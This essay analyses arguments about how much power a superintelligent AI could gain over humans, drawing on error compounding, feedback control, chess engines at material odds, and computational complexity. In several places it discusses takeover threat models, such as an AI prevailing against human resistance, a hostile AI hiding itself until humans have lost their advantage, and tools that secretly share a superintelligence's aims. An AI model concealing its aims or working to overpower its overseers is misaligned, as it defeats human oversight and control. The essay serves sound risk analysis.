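# Absolute Limits and Relative Advantage in Arguments about Superintelligent Power

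## Two inferences from limits to weakness

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will build one and about how much power it would have. The question of power matters most if the system pursues aims that conflict with human aims and prevails despite human resistance. Many sceptics argue that this danger is small because there are things that no mind could do much better than people do, or that no mind could foresee.

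In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) draw limits on superintelligence from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. They imagine an agent with unlimited computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. This agent is far stronger than the definition above requires, so its limits also apply to weaker systems. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists computing power, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world as limits that AI will soon meet, and infers that the risk is lower and that there is more time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes to them, in its own words, the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless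 and impossible".

People who fear superintelligence mostly grant that limits exist. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting superintelligence development. Its page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* accepts that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power. It rejects the idea that AI will conveniently stop near the human range. So the disagreement is mostly about how far below the limit people are and how much a lead over them matters.

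### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The best performance any agent could reach on a task, given the information and means available | Nobody who calls a fair coin before the toss can expect to be right more than half the time |
| Headroom | The distance between the best human performance and the ceiling | In multiplying ten-digit numbers within a second, people fall far short of a pocket calculator, which makes no mistakes |
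| Relative advantage | How much better one agent performs than a particular rival, whatever the ceiling | A fast cyclist has an advantage over a slow one and none over a motorist |
| Decisive advantage | A lead large enough to settle the outcome of a conflict against the resistance of the other side | An adult can keep a toy from a toddler whatever the toddler does; a slightly older child may not manage it |
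| Control | Keeping a system in, or moving it to, a chosen set of states by acting on it | A thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees |

A performance ceiling depends on both the task and the conditions under which it is done. Someone who may call a coin toss while the coin is in the air, using a fast camera and a computer, has a different ceiling from someone who must call it beforehand.

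Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why headroom can be small. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Most children, for example, learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe. Other tasks are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Heninger and Johnson study the hard tasks, and they say there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample headroom.

### The argument from ceilings

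With its silent steps written in, the argument from ceilings runs as follows.

1. Performance on a task has a ceiling.
2. *Unstated:* the best humans already perform close to that ceiling.
3. So an AI cannot perform much better than the best humans.
4. *Unstated:* a small lead in performance has only small effects.
5. So an AI cannot overpower humans.

The existence of a ceiling does not show how close people are to it, so a sceptic has to show that they are close for each task that would matter in a conflict. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, but nobody has measured the ceiling for engineering or military planning, so a sceptic has to rely on a general argument there. According to the forum post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, sceptics would need to claim that humanity has already found the world's predictable structure and that what is left is close to pure noise. The post notes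 that this claim is hard to defend because it must be strong enough to rule out a superintelligence yet weak enough to allow the further human progress that nearly everyone expects. Without such an argument, the post concludes, there is no principled reason to be confident that little regularity is left. This conclusion supports only uncertainty, so a sceptic with real evidence about a particular task can still win the argument about that task.

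*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives the closest examination of the other unstated step, from small leads to small effects. It reconstructs a sceptical argument in eight steps. According to this argument, most tasks are computationally hard, so the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals and earns only slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term consequences. The essay disputes nearly every step, and its reply to the last two does not depend on computing. Competition often rewards rank, so a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and its owner takes the winner's purse. A shipping company with profit margins of a few per cent also gains a great deal by removing the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes.

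Small leads also accumulate. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about 45% more money after forty years. This is a large difference from a small edge, but it builds slowly and does not give the investor control of the market. Whether a small lead has large effects depends on the rules of the contest and on how many times the advantage applies.

### How errors compound over a plan

A slight gain in accuracy can change an outcome greatly or hardly at all. Suppose a plan has *n* steps, each step fails with probability *e*, and one failure ruins the plan. The chance of success is then (1 − *e*)^*n*.

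| Steps in the plan | Error per step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | about 13% |
| 100 | 0.2% | about 82% |
| 10 | 32% | about 2.1% |
| 10 | 30% | about 2.8% |

In the plan of 100 steps, the better agent gains 1.8 percentage points per step and succeeds about six times as often. In the plan of 10 steps, suppose the 30% is irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect forecaster because nothing anyone can know in time determines the outcome. Here the better agent gains 2 points per step, slightly more than in the long plan, but its chance of success stays under 3%. The gain in points is therefore a poor guide to the gain in success, which depends on the share of the error that the better agent removes: nine-tenths in the long plan and one-sixteenth in the short one.

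In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the same formula to find how long a task an agent can complete. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the length at which it succeeds with probability *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, an error rate of 2% per step allows about 34 steps, and a rate of 0.2% allows about 346. But if each step has an irreducible error of 30%, even a perfect agent has less than a 50% chance of completing a two-step plan. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short tasks can suggest diminishing returns, with each further unit of computing adding less performance than the last, while the length of task that a model can finish grows fast.

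As Sinha and colleagues state, the formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never corrects an error. In their own experiment, accuracy was not constant. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answered without intermediate reasoning, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the experimenters planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

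The pattern is unsettled on more realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, studied results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can finish, counted in the time a human needs. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time explained the results well. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, more steeply for humans than for AI agents.

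Even this correction is in doubt. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot establish a falling failure rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In an older release of METR's data, they are evidence against a falling rate for the five frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In a newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The percentages in the table are best read as an illustration of how errors multiply, not as a forecast for any real plan.

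The most important assumption here is that agents cannot recover from errors. Suppose instead that an agent notices and repairs half of its errors before they do harm. In the plan of 100 steps, the weaker agent's chance of success rises from 13% to about 37% and the stronger agent's from 82% to about 90%, which narrows the gap. In the plan of 10 steps with 30% irreducible error, the chance of success rises from 2.8% to about 20%. Better foresight could not have produced this gain, because the error was irreducible, but the agent could still observe what happened and respond to it.

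### The argument from unpredictability

Responding to events is also what the second common argument leaves out.

1. Beyond a certain time, no agent can predict this system.
2. *Unstated:* to control a system, an agent must predict it that far ahead.
3. So no agent can control this system.

A thermostat is a counterexample to the unstated premise. It does not forecast the weather, open windows or the number of guests. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this repeated measurement and correction feedback. A controller that uses feedback must measure and act faster than disturbances grow, and it needs a rough estimate of what its next action will do, but it does not need a forecast of where the system would be next month without control.

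Even *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), written mainly by Heninger and Johnson, makes this point. It says that detailed weather forecasts beyond about ten days are out of reach, but that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust their inputs daily. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a similar claim, paraphrased from the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." This is too hopeful as a general claim. Many unstable processes are beyond anyone's control because nobody can influence them strongly enough, or because measurements arrive too late.

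The unstated premise is true of some plans. An agent that can act only once, and cannot correct anything afterwards, does need a forecast that reaches all the way to its goal. AI Impacts describes a story of this type that circulates among people who worry about AI, in which a confined system says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone with the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. Chaos is a good reason to dismiss that story, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a system that stays in contact with events and revises its plan every hour. Such a system is vulnerable in another way, because it needs continuing access to sensors and means of acting, which its opponents can try to cut off.

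Heninger and Johnson's own claim about people is more careful than the bare argument. They write that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence might find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over a person. This may well be right, but someone who wants a signature on a contract does not need to foresee the signer's every thought, and can try another approach when one fails.

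### The mirror-image mistake

People who expect superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful can also skip steps in their reasoning. A high limit on performance shows that better performance is possible, but not that a given AI has reached it or that the extra performance would win a conflict. A lead on one task doesn't show that an AI would win either. Calculators have been better than every human at arithmetic for decades, and this has given them no power over people. Anyone arguing that a lead would give an AI a decisive advantage has to specify which tasks settle the conflict, what resources each side starts with, and what the losing side does once it notices it is losing.

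An opponent's resistance can sharply lower a plan's chance of success. The agent with a 0.2% error rate per step has an 82% chance of completing its 100-step plan. If an opponent contests one step and cuts its chance of success to 50%, the chance of completing the plan falls to about 41%. With five such steps, it falls below 3%. An agent that can recover from failures or has several plans will do better, but accuracy on the other 95 steps cannot make up for the five contested ones.

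The website If Anyone Builds It relies partly on a comparison with human intelligence, which has many limitations but has still left chimpanzees far behind. It says a similar gap "could still open up" between AI and people. The comparison defeats the claim that limits guarantee safety, because it shows that a large gap in ability can go with a large gap in power. It doesn't show whether the gap between a particular AI and its human opponents would be that large. Similarly, the objections in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, if sound, remove a reason for thinking that AI will be weak, but they don't show that it will be overwhelmingly powerful. The essay concludes that anyone who wants to set limits on AI based on computing resources must trace the effects through performance on many tasks to economic and military outcomes. Anyone who wants to prove that AI will have overwhelming power must do the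 same.

### Which humans are the rival?

A superintelligence's relative advantage depends on its rivals, who may be aided humans, meaning people working with AI tools that do not pursue long-term goals of their own. Companies and armies already use AI tools, and the research that leads to a superintelligence would also produce many less capable systems. The chances of aided humans against a superintelligence depend on what they can do with those tools.

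The choice of rival can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that tools cut the human error rate per step in the 100-step plan from 2% to 0.4%. Humans then succeed about 67% of the time instead of 13%, against 82% for the superintelligence. The superintelligence loses most of its lead even though its own capability hasn't changed.

AI Impacts says the odds of a takeover depend on this comparison. If people were close to the ceiling on many skills, "perhaps aided by narrow AI", they might not be at much of a disadvantage. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that humans with such aid could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that do not look inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. It thinks Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller skill gap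 than one might have thought, but do not show that the gap is close to zero.

Tools help only if people have them in time and can trust what they produce. If a person must approve each step, the tool works only at that person's speed. A tool that secretly shares the superintelligence's aims works against the people using it.

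## Chess engines and handicap games

Chess engines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s and have since played one another and human opponents in millions of recorded games. Chess is therefore one of the few activities in which we can estimate the ceiling on performance, the human level and the value of a lead from results.

### What a rating lead is worth

Chess organisations measure strength with the Elo system, which gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If two players have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, the expected score of player A in one game is

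*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400)).

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 rating points raises the expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 0.91. The title of International Master requires a rating of about 2400, and grandmaster about 2500.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* applies the formula to Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of about 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and to Komodo, which the essay identifies as the top engine of 2016, with a rating of 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. The essay treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

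However, an expected score includes draws, so it is not a winning percentage. A score of 0.94 could mean 94 wins and 6 losses in a hundred games, or 88 wins, 12 draws and no losses. In the second case, Carlsen could never win a five-game match and would draw one only by drawing every game, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Correcting for this does not change the essay's conclusion.

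Engines have improved since. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives an estimated rating of 3549 for Stockfish 14, a 2021 version of the leading engine. Its developers have since released stronger versions. Against Carlsen at his peak, a rating of 3549 gives an expected score of about 0.98 per game. These figures are approximate, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and the formula for expected scores is unreliable for very large rating gaps.

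### How close engines are to perfect play

The upper limit of skill in chess is perfect play, which never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn position into a loss. Nobody has computed perfect play, so the evidence about it is indirect. Most experts believe that a game between two perfect players would end in a draw. If so, a player can win only when the opponent makes a mistake, and two nearly perfect players should draw most of their games.

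Strong engines often draw. When DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero played Stockfish in 2017, it won 28 of 100 games from the normal starting position and drew the other 72, according to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*. The two engines also drew 886 of 1,200 further games from popular openings. Organisers of engine tournaments now choose lopsided openings to get more decisive games. Even so, the final of the 29th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, in April 2026, ended 59–41, a gap of about 63 Elo points. In the six seasons before that, the losing finalist scored between 41.5 and 48 out of 100 (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*).

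Draw rates give a rough estimate of the ceiling. If an engine draws a share *d* of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player's rating is higher by 400 × log₁₀((2 − *d*)/*d*) points. The gap is about 100 points if the engine draws 72% of the games and about 190 if it draws half. Even if it draws only one game in ten, the gap is about 510 points.

Nobody knows the true value of *d*. Two engines may draw because they share blind spots, so their draws do not show how they would do against a perfect player. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a position that Stockfish wrongly evaluated as an almost certain win, so engines still have some room to improve.

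Human players are much further from perfect play. Carlsen's peak rating is more than 650 points below the estimate for Stockfish 14, which is itself below perfect play. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who reported in 2013 that even top grandmasters usually matched the engine Rybka's recommendations on no more than about 55% of their moves. Many of the differences were slight, but small errors add up over the dozens of moves in a game.

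### Diminishing returns and a growing lead

In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess as an example of diminishing returns. He pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace. Each doubling of resources therefore added about the same number of points, so each extra processor added less than the one before.

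Felten questioned the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines at an accelerating pace. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, an exponential improvement in the designer yields only a linear improvement in its designs. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so over time *T* it grows roughly as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. He found this plausible but said nobody could be certain that machine design resembles chess in this respect.

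Even if Felten is right about the pace of improvement, the resulting lead could still be large. Each 400-point increase in a player's Elo lead multiplies the ratio of that player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. If an engine's rating rises steadily, this ratio therefore grows exponentially against an opponent of fixed strength. For example, if each doubling of computing power added 50 points, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would add 500 points and raise the engine's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.5 to about 0.95. Improving this way takes a lot of computing power, but human players have no comparable way to catch up.

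Chess engines thus have an overwhelming lead over human players despite diminishing returns. Games such as chess and Go are also extremely hard to compute in the worst case, but this has not stopped computers from beating humans either.

### When extra material beats skill

Handicap games, also called odds games, give the sceptic a better argument. The stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results show how large an advantage in resources must be to outweigh an advantage in skill.

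In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. The games were rapid chess, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds for each move, according to Chess.com's preview, *Man vs. Machine*. Smerdon won 5–1. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, he puts the rating gap at 900 points. With that gap, he could have expected to score about half a point in a hundred games without the handicap.

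Smerdon blundered the extra knight away early in the first game and lost. He then won five in a row by making the games simpler. He gave up pawns to exchange queens, and he chose an opening that locks the centre of the board and leaves little scope for tactics. He found that his best policy was often to simplify almost regardless of what he gave up, even when another move was objectively stronger. In a survey before the match, three-quarters of respondents expected a resounding win for the engine, and very few expected a close result. Smerdon suspects that most people considered only the engine's skill or only his extra knight, and did not weigh one against the other.

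Kaufman (2020), in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match*, reports that another grandmaster, Alex Lenderman, had earlier lost a rapid match to Komodo 2–1 when the engine played with a smaller handicap of two pawns. Larry Kaufman, himself a grandmaster, helped develop Komodo.

The experiment by titotal tested a much weaker player. The blogger has an estimated rating of about 1100, which gives an expected score of less than one in a million against Stockfish 14 on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about twenty games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about thirty more games to win. When Stockfish gave up only a knight, titotal lost every game.

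Exchanging pieces helped titotal, as it had helped Smerdon. In the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more. An extra rook helps less than this count suggests, because it starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game.

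titotal's post argues against a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles likened humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that discussing the details is pointless because the superior player will win. titotal replies that an amateur with an extra queen beats an engine that is far better than any grandmaster. This refutes the claim that greater intelligence wins regardless of each side's resources. titotal acknowledges that it does not show how large an advantage people would need against an AI in a real conflict.

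### Engines trained to play at a disadvantage

Stockfish was also a poor opponent for measuring that threshold, because its search assumes the opponent will find the best replies. Under that assumption, every move loses when the engine is a queen down, so the search provides little basis for choosing moves that a human would find difficult to answer.

The developers of the odds-playing versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had the same problem. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that a longer search makes Leela play worse at a handicap because it "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", so Leela chooses the move that would hold out longest against another engine. The developers therefore limited the search to 20,000 positions per move when Leela starts without a knight, which takes about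 a second, and to 800 when it starts without a queen. They also trained networks specifically for handicap play.

Leela did much better with a specialised network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches in which Leela started without a knight against grandmasters of almost identical rating. In March 2024 David Navara beat a version with an ordinary network, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December 2024 Awonder Liang lost to a version with a specialised network, with one win, six losses and seven draws. In the games where each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. The samples are small, but later results against even stronger players support the same conclusion.

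Games this fast are called blitz, and in blitz an extra knight is no longer enough for the best human players to win. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, scored half a point in nine games in January 2025. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost 14–2. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela gave up a rook. He drew a match at an even faster speed, called bullet, when Leela gave up a queen.

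People do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former American champion rated 2473, played Leela with an extra knight. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela usually moved within two seconds. Blass (2025), in the same forum discussion as Kaufman, quotes the result as two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. Another participant complained that Leela was giving up time as well as a knight. Kaufman replied that tests showed extra time would have made Leela weaker.

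The largest test at slow speeds took place in November 2025 at a chess club in Jerusalem, where each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela gave up a rook to opponents with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. In every game Leela lost, its opponent had an accuracy score of at least 97%, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's.

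In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. At first the players had three minutes per game, and Leela scored over 86% against strong players, so the organisers added one second per move. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, 20–14, and even he had a losing record on his first day.

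The table gives the approximate rating at which a person would score half the points against Leela. The figures are the developers' own, from Kaufman and the project, and several are based on only a few games.

| What Leela gives up | Blitz | Classical (an hour or more per player) |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | about 3050, above any human | about 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| A rook | about 2900 | about 2400, an International Master |
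| Two knights | no estimate | about 2000, a strong club player |
| A queen, in return for a knight | about 2600 | no estimate |
| A queen | close to 2400 | no estimate |

With a rook as the handicap, slower play lowers the rating a person needs by about 500 points. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman guessed that Nakamura, with an extra knight, would be evenly matched at ten minutes plus five seconds per move. Thinking time is also a resource, and it affects the results about as much as the missing piece does.

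With a rating of about 1100, titotal beat Stockfish easily with an extra queen, but the row for the queen shows that a person needs to be more than a thousand points stronger to match Leela at the same handicap in blitz. Part of the difference may be due to the clock, since titotal gives no time limit for the human side, and part is due to the opponent. In a comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the version of titotal's post on the forum LessWrong, a much stronger amateur reports beating Stockfish 16 on the first attempt when it gave up a rook, but losing badly to Leela when it gave up a queen.

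Engines are probably near the ceiling in ordinary chess, which starts from an equal position. These results show that they had much more room to improve at beating a fallible person from a losing position. Kaufman expects the odds-playing versions to keep improving faster than engines can at standard chess. A sceptic who measured the value of an extra knight in 2020, using an engine built for equal positions, would have overestimated how well that advantage would protect a grandmaster in blitz five years later.

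The sceptic can still point out that a limit remains, even though it has moved. Benjamin won his match, and no amount of skill would save an engine that had only its king. A material advantage is also worth more to a stronger player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If that pattern held elsewhere, tools that made people more competent would also make their other resources more useful to them.

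Humans aided by chess engines could erase the machine's lead, but only by letting an engine choose their moves. A person who copied Stockfish's moves would play as well as Stockfish and would also have the extra piece, so the project refuses its prizes to anyone it suspects of using an engine. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that by 2018 teams of humans and machines no longer played better than the machines alone.

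### How the ceiling looks from below

Before engines were strong, a good player had no easy way to see how much better chess could be played. Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about such a player. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small American town, believes he has reached the top tier of chess, where players all know the important lessons and differ only in style. When an International Master named Mr. Assi visits, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. Tessa, a young woman in the town, points out that those odds would require a rating of about 2330, which Humman does not have.

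Humman defends his estimate by appealing to diminishing returns. He says Assi may have played three times as many games but may be only 10% better at any particular tactic, because the most valuable lessons come first. He also objects that one number cannot describe a player, since different people are better at different tactics.

Humman then loses and attributes the loss to luck, because he did not foresee the capture of his last rook. He does not realise that Assi held back to prolong the game. Afterwards he suggests that they team up to cover each other's weaknesses, but Assi declines because Humman has nothing to add.

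That evening Humman complains to Tessa about Assi's arrogance and repeats his objection to ratings. She answers that a rating requires only a regular pattern of results, where if player A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. It does not assume any single faculty inside the player's head. A player with more talent and more practice is likely to be better at most tactics.

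The story is an argument against judging how close people are to the ceiling by how much better they can imagine doing. Players who cannot see their mistakes have little reason to think they made any, so their play feels close to perfect whether or not it is. This weakens any claim that the best humans must be near the limit in engineering or strategy because nobody can picture anything much better. The feeling is sometimes right, though, since people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Yudkowsky could also make his fictional visitor as strong as he liked, whereas the evidence that human chess players are far from the ceiling comes from thousands of games against engines.

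### What does not carry over from chess

Assi concedes that chess is narrower than the world, and that this is why one player can simply be better than another. Both players can see the whole board, so Smerdon knew which pieces Komodo had left and could plan his exchanges. He also knew from the start that he was in a contest. One reader of titotal's post objects that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might learn of the conflict only after losing their advantage. Hidden information can also hurt the AI, which would have to guess at human preparations and could not check its guesses safely.

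The rules of chess are also fixed. A captured piece does not come back, which is why exchanges favour the side with more material. Outside chess, a side that starts with little can invent new weapons or persuade its opponents' allies to change sides, and titotal agrees that such options favour the more intelligent party. But humans could also switch off an AI that was caught early, since, as titotal notes, it would still depend on them for its electricity and servers.

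Ordinary chess also begins with equal material, so Elo ratings measure how much skill helps when the two sides have the same resources. The handicap games measure this for unequal resources, but only in units such as knights and rooks. We have no way to convert a rook into an equivalent number of factories or soldiers, so wars between unequal forces are better evidence of how far skill can make up for numbers.

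Finally, chess players can practise against the same opponent, and losing does them little harm. Smerdon lost his first game to Komodo before he found a method that worked, and Xiong had already played many fast games against Leela at queen odds. Leela's developers had practice too, since the odds-playing versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. In a conflict over control of the world, people might not get a second chance, and an AI that revealed itself too early might not either.

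## Problems that are provably hard to compute

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Its results apply to every possible program, so some sceptics use them to argue that a superintelligence could do little more than people can.

### What the theory proves

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. With five cities there are 120 possible orders, few enough to check by hand. With fifty there are more than 10⁶⁴, and Discover (1993) estimated that a supercomputer would need 10⁴⁶ years to check them all. Better methods skip most of the routes, but every known method that guarantees the shortest route takes exponential time in the worst case, meaning that each extra city multiplies the time by a roughly constant factor.

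Computer scientists count a problem as efficiently solvable, and place it in the class P, if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, it may be hard to find out whether there is a route through every city on a list that is shorter than 10,000 kilometres, but a computer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The route problem, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard, as are hundreds of other problems of practical importance.

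Despite the name, nobody has proved that NP-hard problems are hard. Aaronson (2017) explains in *P ?= NP* that their hardness depends on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe. Mathematicians have proved unconditionally that some other problems are hard, including chess extended to boards of any size. All these results concern the worst case and the rate of growth, so they do not tell us how long a computer needs to find the shortest route through a particular list of cities.

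### Naam's argument

The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam used this theory in a 2014 essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI redesigns itself and becomes vastly more intelligent almost at once. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his main example, computational chemistry, which predicts the behaviour of molecules from physics. Chemists have worked on this since the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, but the calculations are still hard because the amount of computation they need grows so steeply with the size of the molecule.

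The table shows how much larger a problem a faster computer can solve in the same time, for four rates of growth.

| Cost of a problem of size *n* | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster | A trillion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000 times larger | a million times larger | a trillion times larger |
| *n*² | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger | a million times larger |
| *n*⁷ | 2.7 times larger | 7 times larger | 52 times larger |
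| 2ⁿ | 10 units larger | 20 units larger | 40 units larger |

Naam says that the fastest methods in computational chemistry scale as *n*², where *n* is the size of the molecule, and are also the least accurate. The method chemists usually treat as the standard of accuracy for small molecules scales roughly as *n*⁷, so a trillionfold increase in computing power lets them model a molecule only about 52 times larger. The computation needed to treat the quantum mechanics exactly grows exponentially with the size of the molecule on an ordinary computer.

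Naam then supposes that designing minds is similar. If the difficulty of a design rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. This successor would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer. In a follow-up post, Naam presented a reader's spreadsheet in which almost every assumption of non-linear difficulty made the growth of intelligence level off. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist Dvorsky, he summarised the idea by saying that for NP-hard problems, "exponentially more computing power gets you something like linear progress". He also pointed to drug development, where progress has slowed although computers have improved.

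Some results that Naam does not use strengthen the argument. Aaronson notes that for many NP problems, no fast method can guarantee an answer reasonably close to the best one unless P equals NP. Computer scientists also conjecture that some NP problems are hard for typical inputs and for quantum computers. If the tasks that decide a conflict were all this hard, an AI with a million times our computing power could handle problems only about twenty units larger than those we can handle.

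Naam accepts that people could in principle build machines more intelligent than themselves. He denies only that such a machine could quickly make itself "infinitely smart". A 2025 post on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, goes further. It describes hard problems as boxes that surround an AI just as they surround us, and that no intelligence can escape.

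### Typical cases and good approximations

The sceptical argument reconstructed in *Complexity no Bar to AI* assumes that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, and that an agent can solve such tasks only when they are small. The essay's reply is that the theory covers exact answers to the worst cases, which practical work seldom needs. Many real problems have a structure that makes them much easier than the worst case. For instance, one planning program solved a benchmark problem with almost 20 million yes-or-no variables in under 15 seconds, not counting the time taken to translate the problem into logic.

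Route planning is a good test of this reply because researchers have kept records for decades. In 1992 the largest solved problem had 3,038 cities. In 2001 a team found the shortest route through 15,112 places in Germany, using 22.6 years of computer time across 110 processors, according to the University of Waterloo's *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP*. In December 2024 researchers found a walking route to 81,998 bars in South Korea, and the University of Waterloo reports that proving it was the shortest took another two months.

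The number of cities in a travelling salesman problem is a poor guide to its difficulty, so the exponential worst case is little help in predicting how hard a given map will be. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a problem with 33,708 cities for which nobody has proved a route to be the shortest, although the best known route is at most about 0.03% longer than the shortest possible.

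Approximation helps even more. The largest standard challenge is to find the shortest tour of 1,904,711 populated places and research stations around the world. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.516 million kilometres long. A 2007 calculation proved that no tour can be shorter than about 7.512 million kilometres, so Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the best possible one.

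This result shows that NP-hard problems can be tractable even when they are large. It also leaves a superintelligence almost no room to improve on this task. Between September 2003 and October 2025, researchers shortened the best known tour by about 1,530 kilometres, or 0.02%, and a perfect planner could save at most another 3,540 kilometres. To remove its last one or two per cent of waste, the shipping company would need to find most of the savings outside this kind of calculation, perhaps in better forecasts of traffic and orders.

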